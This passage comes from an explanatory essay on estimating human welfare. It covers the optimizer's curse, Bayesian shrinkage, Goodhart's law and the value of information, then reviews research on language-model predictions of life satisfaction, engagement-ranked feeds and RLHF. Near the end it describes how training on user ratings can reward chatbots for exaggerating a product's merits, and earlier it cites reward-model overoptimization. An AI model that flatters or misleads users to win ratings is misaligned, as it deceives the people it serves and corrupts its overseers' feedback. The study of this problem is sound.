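In the example, the patient overestimated A by 0.5 points and B by 2. Her underestimate of A is therefore −0.5, and the limit on her loss is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 points. Her actual loss is 1 point, which is 0.5 below the limit because she estimated B to be 0.5 points better than A. If she had overestimated both options by two more points, the limit would still be 1.5, because the underestimate of A would fall by two and the overestimate of B would rise by two.

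Someone who doesn't know which option is best can still use a limit on how wrong her estimates are. If she is sure that none of them is wrong by more than one point, she can choose the option with the highest estimate and lose at most two points compared with the best option. If that estimate is at least two points higher than every other, no other option can be better.

An equal error for every treatment can still do harm if the patient can refuse treatment. She knows how she feels now, so if she overestimates how she will feel after each treatment by two points, she may agree to an operation that leaves her worse off. Errors can also mislead people who rank the options correctly. In the dialysis study by Riis and colleagues, healthy people were right that patients' average mood was lower than their own, but they greatly overestimated the difference. Someone who made that mistake might take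 a large risk to avoid dialysis.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one that is overestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of their examples, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 points.

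The loss formula explains why this happens in general. The welfare lost is never negative, so the overestimate of the chosen option is always at least as large as the overestimate of the best one. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so if the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of the best option averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes put another option ahead of the best one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this proof.

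The problem gets worse with more options. Suppose n options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is below x only if all n errors are, which has a probability of Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

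∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 0.85 with 3 options and 1.54 with 10. With 100 options it is 2.51, half the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, all these figures double. The average grows ever more slowly as options are added, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper limit of √(2 ln n).

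When the options are equally good, the chooser will be disappointed but could not have chosen better. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
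| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after learning of an error in their simulation. The original paper gave a figure of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

The curse does harm when someone compares the winning estimate with a more reliable one. Suppose an official estimates the effects of ten new welfare programmes and compares the most promising with the current programme, whose effects are well known. If all eleven are equally good, the winner will still look better than the current programme by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, and the official may pay for a change that helps nobody.

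The optimizer's curse is weaker when the estimates being compared share the same error. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. Similarly, a patient who is in a cheerful mood when she thinks about her treatments may overestimate them all equally.

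Differences in reliability make the problem worse, because an option with a very noisy estimate is more likely to rank first by luck. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this problem. If reliability varies enough between options, the one with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice.

### Correcting for luck

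Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism, and more so the noisier it is. The chooser starts with a *prior*, her view of how good such options usually are and how much they vary, before she sees the estimates. She then combines it with each estimate and ranks the results. If true welfare and errors both follow normal distributions, the formula is

corrected estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (E − m)

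where m is the prior mean, τ is the standard deviation of true welfare across options, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. An estimate with no noise stays as it is, and a very noisy one moves almost all the way to m.

Suppose a woman is choosing a care home for her father. Residents' average welfare in the county's homes is 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 between homes. Residents of the same home also differ, with a standard deviation of 2. At Ashfield she speaks to four residents picked at random, whose welfare averages 7. At Beechwood she has time for only one, who is at 8. The average of four residents has an error of 2/√4 = 1, while the single resident's has an error of 2. The corrected estimates are:

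Ashfield: 5 + 1/(1 + 1) × (7 − 5) = 6

Beechwood: 5 + 1/(1 + 4) × (8 − 5) = 5.6

She should choose Ashfield, although Beechwood has the higher raw score. One happy resident is weak evidence that a home is unusually good.

If the prior is right, this correction removes the curse. Each corrected estimate is already the expected welfare given all her evidence. She learns nothing more about Ashfield by noticing that it ranked first, so its corrected estimate needs no further reduction.

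If she had spoken to four residents at each home, the correction would have lowered both scores without changing their order. The correction would still have mattered if Ashfield charged more, because she would need to know how much better it was. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction in experiments also depends on the decision-maker's goal, such as estimating the winner's value accurately or minimizing regret.

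Ben-Haim raises the problem of where to get the prior for this method. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves, for instance by using scores from every home in the county to find m and τ. Statisticians call this a hierarchical analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler used this approach, and the blogger did much the same in a paper a year later.

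A wrong prior can lead to the wrong choice. If the county's homes actually vary with a standard deviation of 3, the corrected estimates are 6.8 for Ashfield and 7.1 for Beechwood, so the woman should choose Beechwood on the same evidence. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a mistaken prior removes the guarantee against disappointment. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, suggest that choosing a winner may make the result even more sensitive to the prior. They work at Meta, which tests many product changes at once, and they propose adjusting the correction separately for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

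Ben-Haim offers a method that needs no prior, though the choice then depends on what the woman thinks is good enough. She decides on the lowest welfare she would accept for her father, then picks the home whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its usual error without his welfare falling below that level. If she would accept 5, Ashfield's estimate could be too high by (7 − 5)/1 = 2 times its usual error, and Beechwood's by (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 times, so she picks Ashfield. If she insists on 6.5, the figures are 0.5 and 0.75, so she picks Beechwood.

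A bias shared by all the data is harder to correct, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. Suppose Beechwood's manager introduces visitors only to cheerful residents. If the woman speaks to ten of them, σ falls and she gives their answers more weight, so her corrected estimate moves closer to the inflated figure. A health service that asks more doctors about life with a disability has the same problem if the doctors share a bleak view of it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) includes a proof that different statistical models can produce similar estimates of a decision rule's benefit that are all too high.

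### When a measure becomes a target

The woman's choice didn't affect what the residents told her. But if the council pays care homes according to their residents' scores, managers have a reason to raise the scores in any way they can. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

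*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. One is *regressional* and closely resembles the optimizer's curse. If a basketball team picks players only by height, the tallest players will usually be less exceptional at basketball than they are in height, because height is only partly related to skill. Bayesian correction works here because picking tall players doesn't change how height and skill are related. With the other three, the old relationship no longer holds:

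- *Causal*: Residents who feel well join in the singing, so attendance is a sign of welfare. A home that makes everyone attend has more singers, but they are no happier.
- *Extremal*: In ordinary homes, calm residents tend to be contented ones. A home that pursued calm at all costs would sedate everybody.
- *Adversarial*: A manager coaches residents on what to say to the inspector.

Bayesian correction would not have alerted the council to the sedated residents, because it relies on data from ordinary homes. In those homes calm was a good sign, and none of them had made its residents that calm.

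Pursuing a measure too hard may be useless, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove that the difference depends on how often very large gaps arise between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are rare enough, a home with an outstanding score is probably a good home, but if they are more common, the homes with the highest scores may mostly be those whose scores are badly wrong. Training an AI model on ratings can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to write longer answers that are no better.

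### When better evidence is worth its cost

Jackson's doctor, Jill, might also be able to find out which drug would cure John. If a blood test could identify it for certain, he would get a complete cure worth 50 instead of a partial one worth 40. The test is worth up to 10, so Jill should order it if its expense, delay and discomfort together come to less than 10 on the same scale.

A less reliable test may be worth nothing. If it is right 90% of the time, following it has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) = 35, which is less than the 40 from drug A, so she would prescribe A whatever the result. Following the test is better than prescribing A only if the test is right more than 14 times out of 15, or about 93% of the time.

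For someone who wants only to choose well, evidence is worth gathering only if it might change the choice. Its expected value is the chance that it will change the choice multiplied by the average gain when it does. Suppose the woman choosing a care home could speak to three more residents at Beechwood. If their welfare averaged more than about 6.7, Beechwood's corrected estimate would overtake Ashfield's. On her original prior, this has about a 23% chance of happening, and the average gain if it did would be about 0.32 points. The visit would therefore raise her father's expected welfare by 0.23 × 0.32 ≈ 0.07 points. That is a small gain, but he may live there for years, and the visit takes an afternoon.

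Evidence is most valuable when the options differ enough for a mistake to matter, but not so much that the best one is already obvious. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, knowing the true values is worth nothing if there is no gap between the options. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, the chooser is wrong 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 points each time, so knowing the true values would be worth between 0.27 and 0.54 points on average. With a gap of 3, each mistake loses at least 3 points, but mistakes are so rare that the same knowledge is worth only about 0.1 points.

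The choice between curing 100 patients and saving 50 lives depended on whether a year with the condition was worth 0.6 or 0.8 of a healthy one. The two programmes are equally good at a value of 2/3, so a study that might move the estimate across that threshold could be very useful. If every plausible estimate were above 0.8, the health service would save the lives whatever the study found. The study is also more useful if the decision affects more people, but patients may go without treatment while officials wait for the results.

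Removing all uncertainty would cost too much. Smith and Winkler imagine a decision that is analysed for $50,000 but whose true values would cost millions to calculate. If a health service suspects that the public exaggerates how bad a condition is, it would learn more by asking a few hundred patients about their moods at random moments than by asking another 10,000 healthy people to imagine having the condition.

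## How accurate are AI estimates of human welfare?

AI models can produce estimates of welfare much faster than researchers can ask a few hundred patients about their moods. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) collected more than 560,000 estimates of people's life satisfaction from six *language models* in four days. Language models are programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing.

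Researchers check AI estimates of welfare against people's own reports, which are also estimates. A model can therefore score well by matching those reports and still be wrong about people's welfare.

### Early tests with scenes and videos

The first tests were about ranking. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, paid workers to write pairs of short scenarios and say which would be more pleasant for a typical American. Biting into an apple that turns out to be sour, for example, beats biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. The researchers then trained models to give each scenario s a score U(s), using the formula

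probability that s₁ is more pleasant than s₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂)))

If one scenario scores 2 points higher than another, the formula gives an 88% chance that it is more pleasant. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The test therefore measures only relative accuracy.

The best model ranked 81.9% of the pairs correctly, and 67.4% in a harder set. Guessing would get 50% in either set. Some scores made little sense. One model gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7, and it rated winning $100,000 slightly higher than winning $101,000.

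Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, using silent video clips of about 14 seconds. Their best model picked the more pleasant of two clips 86.7% of the time, but it put groups of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time (guessing would get 17%). The people who ranked these clips had watched them, so their judgements were closer to experience than guesses about a typical American. But both teams threw out pairs that people disagreed about. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair only if at least eight of nine people gave the same answer, so we can learn little from the scores about scenes that please some viewers and upset others.

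### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models could predict individuals' life satisfaction. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. They gave the models a written profile of each person, based on that person's answers about things like age, income, health and freedom. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Newer models from the same developers have since replaced all four.

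*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the study's preprint, reports that predictions by GPT and Llama were off by 1.57 points on average, and those by Gemma, the least accurate model, by 1.80. Two ordinary regressions, which are formulas fitted to survey data, were off by only 1.37. The preprint's sample prompt used a scale from 0 to 10, but the survey's scale starts at 1. This mismatch may have added slightly to the models' errors.

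The regressions also had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the life satisfaction of 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%, while the language models were given nobody's answers. So the comparison shows that a government with survey data should use a regression, but it doesn't show how well a language model would do with the same data. Even the regressions were off by 1.37 points, so much of what makes one person more satisfied than another was either missing from the profiles or too complicated for a simple formula.

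Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that unemployment or marriage changes a person's life satisfaction by about 0.4 points, roughly the gap between Gemma and the regressions. This comparison can mislead because noise in predictions about individuals matters much less for a large group than bias does, but the researchers also found several biases.

The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Some of this is expected from any noisy estimate, and the regressions had the same problem. But it was worse for the language models, which makes them a poor way to find the people who most need help.

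The four models also misjudged how much people's circumstances affect their life satisfaction. They exaggerated the effects of poor health and unemployment, and understated those of income and feeling free. All except Claude also exaggerated the benefit of education. Healthy people make a similar error about health when they imagine life on dialysis.

Differences between countries almost disappeared from the predictions. After adjustment for income, health and other circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2, even though every profile named the person's country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than the models predicted, and people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe much less.

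### Two explanations for the errors

One explanation is that the models learned mostly from text written in rich, English-speaking countries. The researchers found larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users, which supports this explanation. Income also made more difference to life satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere. These patterns don't prove that missing text caused the errors, because several of the poorer countries also had many dissatisfied people, and the models did badly with dissatisfied people in general.

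If a model lacks information about a region, supplying it should improve its estimates. After the same adjustments, Claude had placed life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with or above that in the United States. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, it placed all four below the United States, closer to the survey results but still too high. The hint nearly gave Claude the answer, and it also changed its predictions for Latin American countries, which the hint had not mentioned.

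The other explanation is that models treat things as alike when people describe them in similar words. Education and success often appear together in writing, for example, so a model might overestimate how satisfied educated people are. To test this, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used an AI model to write fake research papers about things no real study could have covered. The papers reported that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers showed the papers to each language model and then added one of seven statements to people's profiles. Two statements came from the papers. The other five, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends, were new to the models, and their wording changed gradually from close to the unicorn statement to close to the dinosaur statement.

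Predictions from GPT, Gemma and Llama fell gradually from one end of the series to the other. If these models had applied the findings only to unicorn voices and dinosaurs, the five new statements would have made no difference. When the papers reported the opposite findings, the predictions rose instead, and when the papers were about unrelated inventions, the predictions showed no trend. Claude's predictions tended in the same direction as the other models' but did not differ significantly from those it made without the papers.

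This shows that wording can drive predictions, but not that it caused the errors about real people. In this test, the wording was the only information available to the models. A person who had read that unicorn voices make people happier might also guess that fairy whispers do. Claude, the model least affected by the fake papers, was also the only one that didn't exaggerate the benefit of education, which is what we would expect if wording caused the errors. But four models are too few to confirm this, and Claude understated the differences between countries too.

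### Newer models

Powdthavee's study repeated the exercise in September 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. He measured how much the predictions varied, not how far they were from each person's answer, so the study doesn't show whether accuracy has improved.

Among people with similar incomes, Gemini's predictions varied 24% less than the real answers, and the other five models' predictions varied 53% to 60% less. But all six models correctly predicted more variation among poor people than among rich people. In the lowest income group, the spread of real answers was about 45% above average, and the spread of Claude's predictions was 58% above its own average. The models also broadly identified which income groups had the most people with very low satisfaction, though they often misjudged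 how many such people there were.

Predictions that vary too little may sound like a fault, but good predictions *should* vary less than the answers. If the profiles account for a share r of the variation in people's answers, then

spread of the best possible predictions = √r × spread of the answers

where spread means standard deviation. If r is a quarter, the best predictions vary half as much as the answers. The spread of Gemini's predictions was 76% of the real spread, which would be ideal only if the profiles accounted for about 58% of the variation (0.76² ≈ 0.58). If they accounted for less, some of Gemini's extra spread was error. A model could match the real spread exactly by adding random numbers to its predictions, but that would make them worse. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions also produced predictions with too little spread.

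The spread matters more when someone uses the predictions in place of a survey. An official who used them to count the people at 3 or below would probably miss many, even if each prediction was the best guess for that person.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared how accurately several language models and a simple lookup based on demographic details predicted individuals' survey answers. When asked for a single answer to World Values Survey questions, every model was 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the lookup. On an American survey, the best model was about as accurate as the lookup. The questions were more about people's values and opinions than their welfare, so a model might do better or worse at predicting life satisfaction.

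### Predicting which life people would choose

Language models have done better at predicting choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of stories to about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4.

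Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first (correlations of 0.33 and 0.36). So the model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

The model did not necessarily know people well. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, so their own earlier choice was still a better guide to what they would choose than the model's. The model had an advantage over other people because its answers were more consistent. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for GPT-5.4. Their rough estimate is that the model picked the life most people really preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

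The choices also imply how much income people would give up for a longer life or for less hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, the values implied by its choices were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they were off by 50% to 150%, although its choices matched people's slightly better. When the model answered at once, which story came first affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

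Nobody lived the lives in these stories, so neither people's choices nor the model's can be compared with experienced welfare. Suppose one story had been about a man on dialysis, which seems to lower people's mood much less than healthy people expect. A model that avoided that story as often as healthy people do would score well for predicting their choices but repeat their mistake about how the life feels. People may also knowingly choose a less pleasant life because they care about something else. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether the model captures what people prefer or copies their biases.

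For some purposes, a person's choice is what matters. A *patient preference predictor* is a proposed program that would estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen, to help relatives and doctors decide for her. The life-stories study is somewhat encouraging because the model was good at finding the majority's preference. But the researchers estimate that on average 20% of people really preferred the other life in a pair. Giving the model each person's age, sex and family situation did not noticeably improve its predictions, and neither did giving it that person's attitudes to work, risk and living longer. A predictor with the same weakness would be least useful for a patient whose wishes are unusual. Choosing between two life stories is also very different from deciding about a ventilator, so a predictor would need testing on patients who can still say what they want.

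### Reading feelings and pain

Some AI systems estimate how people feel from their writing, speech or facial expressions. These systems usually learn from labels supplied by observers, who often misjudge other people's feelings. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) compared the emotion labels people gave their own writing with those given by human readers and language models. Both the readers and the models had significant limitations, but the models did better in nearly every comparison.

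*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels of emotion against speakers' own reports. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the speaker's feelings were and about 0 for how calm or excited the speaker was. When people spoke about something personally significant, the score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Perhaps people show more of what they feel when the subject matters to them, in which case these systems would be less accurate in everyday conversation.

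A system can also track the average mood of a group without being accurate about anyone in it. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured smiles in 405,448 video clips that phones recorded of 233 consenting people over a week. The pattern of smiling across the week closely matched national survey data on happiness (a correlation of 0.92), and the pattern across the day matched earlier results from the day reconstruction method (0.80). But the weekly correlation compares only seven days, and people who smile a lot at their phones may not be happier than people who don't.

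Software that reads pain from a patient's face could help people who can't speak, but its accuracy would depend on whose ratings it learned from. Suppose developers train it on ratings R and penalise it by the square of its error. For patients who look the same to the software, the best prediction is the average rating:

average R = average true pain + average error of the raters

More training data brings the software's estimates closer to the raters' scores, which reflect the raters' bias as well as the patients' pain. Its agreement with nurses could then make it seem accurate, as with the dementia scales. Developers could instead train it on pain ratings given by patients who can speak, but it might still be wrong about patients who can't.

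### When the human answer is wrong

People's own reports can also be wrong, so some of the apparent errors in these studies may come from the survey data rather than the models. In the World Values Survey, Iraq had one of the lowest levels of life satisfaction after adjusting for people's circumstances, and the models failed to predict this. But Powdthavee later noticed that many Iraqis' answers about life satisfaction were nearly identical to their answers about income. This may be a fault in the data, in which case a model that matched the survey would have been less accurate about Iraqis' lives.

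The other differences between countries are hard to interpret as well. If Mexicans tend to choose higher numbers than Ethiopians for the same feeling, part of the gap between their answers comes from how they use the scale. A model that predicted a smaller gap would then be closer to the truth than its score suggests. We can't tell how much of the model's departure from the survey is error, because the survey doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

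Even a model that predicted life satisfaction perfectly would be an unreliable guide to how people feel from day to day. The mood ratings from the dialysis study would allow a more direct test of whether a model can predict those feelings. If its predictions of the patients' moods were closer to the healthy people's guesses than to the patients' own ratings, the model would have learned what people believe about dialysis rather than what living with it is like.

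## What happens when AI systems learn from clicks and ratings?

An AI model's wrong prediction of how dialysis patients feel does no harm until somebody acts on it. Many AI systems already act on estimates of what people want. Social media platforms choose posts with software that learns from what users click on and how long they stay, and companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Clicks reveal decision utility, which can differ from experienced utility, as it did for the man with two toasters. Ratings seem closer to welfare, but people often give them before they know how things will turn out. Both are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because the systems keep changing what they show people to get more clicks or better ratings.

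### When longer visits mean less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be unable to stop while they are in front of him, in which case he would be grateful if the host moved the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have less reason to worry that the guest was eating more than he wanted to.

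In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to her impulses, she goes on to the next without thinking about leaving. If it doesn't, she considers whether she wants to stay. By her own considered standards she wants only so many items, and any she views after that are a waste of time. The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she still wants more.
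- c is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to her impulses, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

On average she views 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. Impulse then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to her and cost her c each. So for each visit

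items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, c is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 19 items and leave her 4 points worse off, so she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Until she stops visiting, every change that lengthens her visits makes her worse off.

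Longer visits can also reflect higher welfare. If the platform had left p at 0 and offered content that held her considered interest for longer, she might also have viewed 14 items, but her welfare would have been 7 instead of 1. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish these cases. The platform in the model makes this mistake even though it aims to maximise its users' welfare, because it has no better evidence of their welfare.

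People may also value moreish content more, so it isn't always bad. If v rose by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, the user's welfare would climb from 5 to 6 as p rose to 0.5, then fall to 4.2 at 0.8. Visits would get longer throughout, so their length would stop being a good guide to her welfare once p passed 0.5.

The model measures a person's welfare by her considered preferences, whereas a hedonist would measure it by how the scrolling feels. It also assumes that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth, so she never keeps using a platform that makes her worse off on average. Real people may estimate wrongly. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) mentions an experiment whose participants expected 20 minutes on Facebook to make them feel better, but it made them feel worse. Someone who makes that mistake every evening could keep visiting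 indefinitely.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues had tested the ranking that February with 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

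The table shows how the tweets chosen by the ranking differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. Yet the participants liked the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less. The model predicts roughly this result when a platform increases use mainly by appealing to impulse.

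The effect on how people felt is less clear. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms want people to come back. Readers did feel happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder (+0.09) and more anxious (+0.12). The study didn't measure whether the extra happiness outweighed the extra anger, sadness and anxiety, so we can't say whether readers were better or worse off.

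One alternative is to rank tweets by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking each person's 20 or so tweets and picking the ten they had rated highest. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger and made readers happier, but partly by leaving out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A user who got this selection might feel better but understand her opponents less, which an objective list theorist would count as a loss.

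These are judgements about single tweets, which people read because a researcher was paying them to. They don't show how somebody feels after an hour of scrolling, or how years of engagement ranking have changed the tweets people write.

### Paying people to leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform can measure its effect on their lives more directly. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. 61% would accept less than $102, and the researchers paid a random group of them to deactivate.

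Those who left gained about an hour a day, and reported spending more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their answers to survey questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations overall, which Allcott and colleagues put at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as therapy. But participants also answered short text messages each day about how they felt, which was the study's closest measure to experience sampling. The improvement in those answers was not statistically significant.

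*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone had agreed to leave for at least a week and knew what the study involved. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

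Leaving Facebook improved their answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is about 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions in a review of 419 trials. Women aged 18 to 24 seemed to gain more from leaving Instagram (0.111), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

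Data from some participants' phones help explain why the effects were so small. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and gives little evidence about life with less screen time.

Both experiments left out people who wanted more money to leave the platforms, and those people may get more from the platforms than the participants did. Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the later experiment completed it. Some of its authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

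The 2018 participants' valuations are harder to reconcile with the surveys. After adjusting the sample to resemble American Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues found that the median person wanted $100 to leave for four weeks, a large sum for giving up something that slightly lowers mood. Four weeks away reduced the amount people wanted for another four by up to 14%. They also used the Facebook app 22% less than the control group several weeks after the experiment, and about 80% agreed that leaving had been good for them. Many of them therefore seem to have overvalued Facebook, but even after four weeks without it, people still wanted a lot of money to leave again.

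Perhaps they were still misjudging how Facebook made them feel. They may also have wanted it for other reasons, just as the people in Benjamin and colleagues' study had other reasons for wanting a higher income. For example, those who left Facebook knew less about the news (by 0.19 standard deviations). A person who leaves alone also loses a place where her friends still are, so she might want much less money to leave if they all left together.

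The experiments give reason to doubt that people who spend more time on a platform are better off for it. They don't show that ranking by engagement causes the harm, because no participant used the same platform with a different ranking.

### A rating can be a forecast

Chatbot developers can get more direct evidence by asking people whether an answer was good. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people typically compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. The chatbot then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, but human feedback still plays a central role,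 according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem can judge it as soon as she has read it, but if she asks which television to buy, the value of the advice depends on how satisfied she is with the television once she has used it. A rating at the end of the conversation therefore measures predicted utility, and it can be wrong in all the usual ways. Unlike a widower predicting his own recovery, she has also just been told what to expect by the chatbot she is rating. Her rating will rise if the chatbot helps her find a better television, but it will also rise if the chatbot exaggerates the merits of a bad one. Training on such ratings rewards both, so exaggerated answers will become more common even if the chatbot has no intention to deceive.

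Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this precise by defining two values for a conversation. Let s stand for the facts that will decide how things turn out, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needs. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, which includes what she believes and affects what she will do. U(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the facts are s and she acts on z. In simplified notation,

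foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability that *she* gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability according to a source that the conversation can't influence. What the chatbot tells her affects both values, because it affects what she buys. But only the foresight value also depends on how well she *expects* the purchase to turn out.

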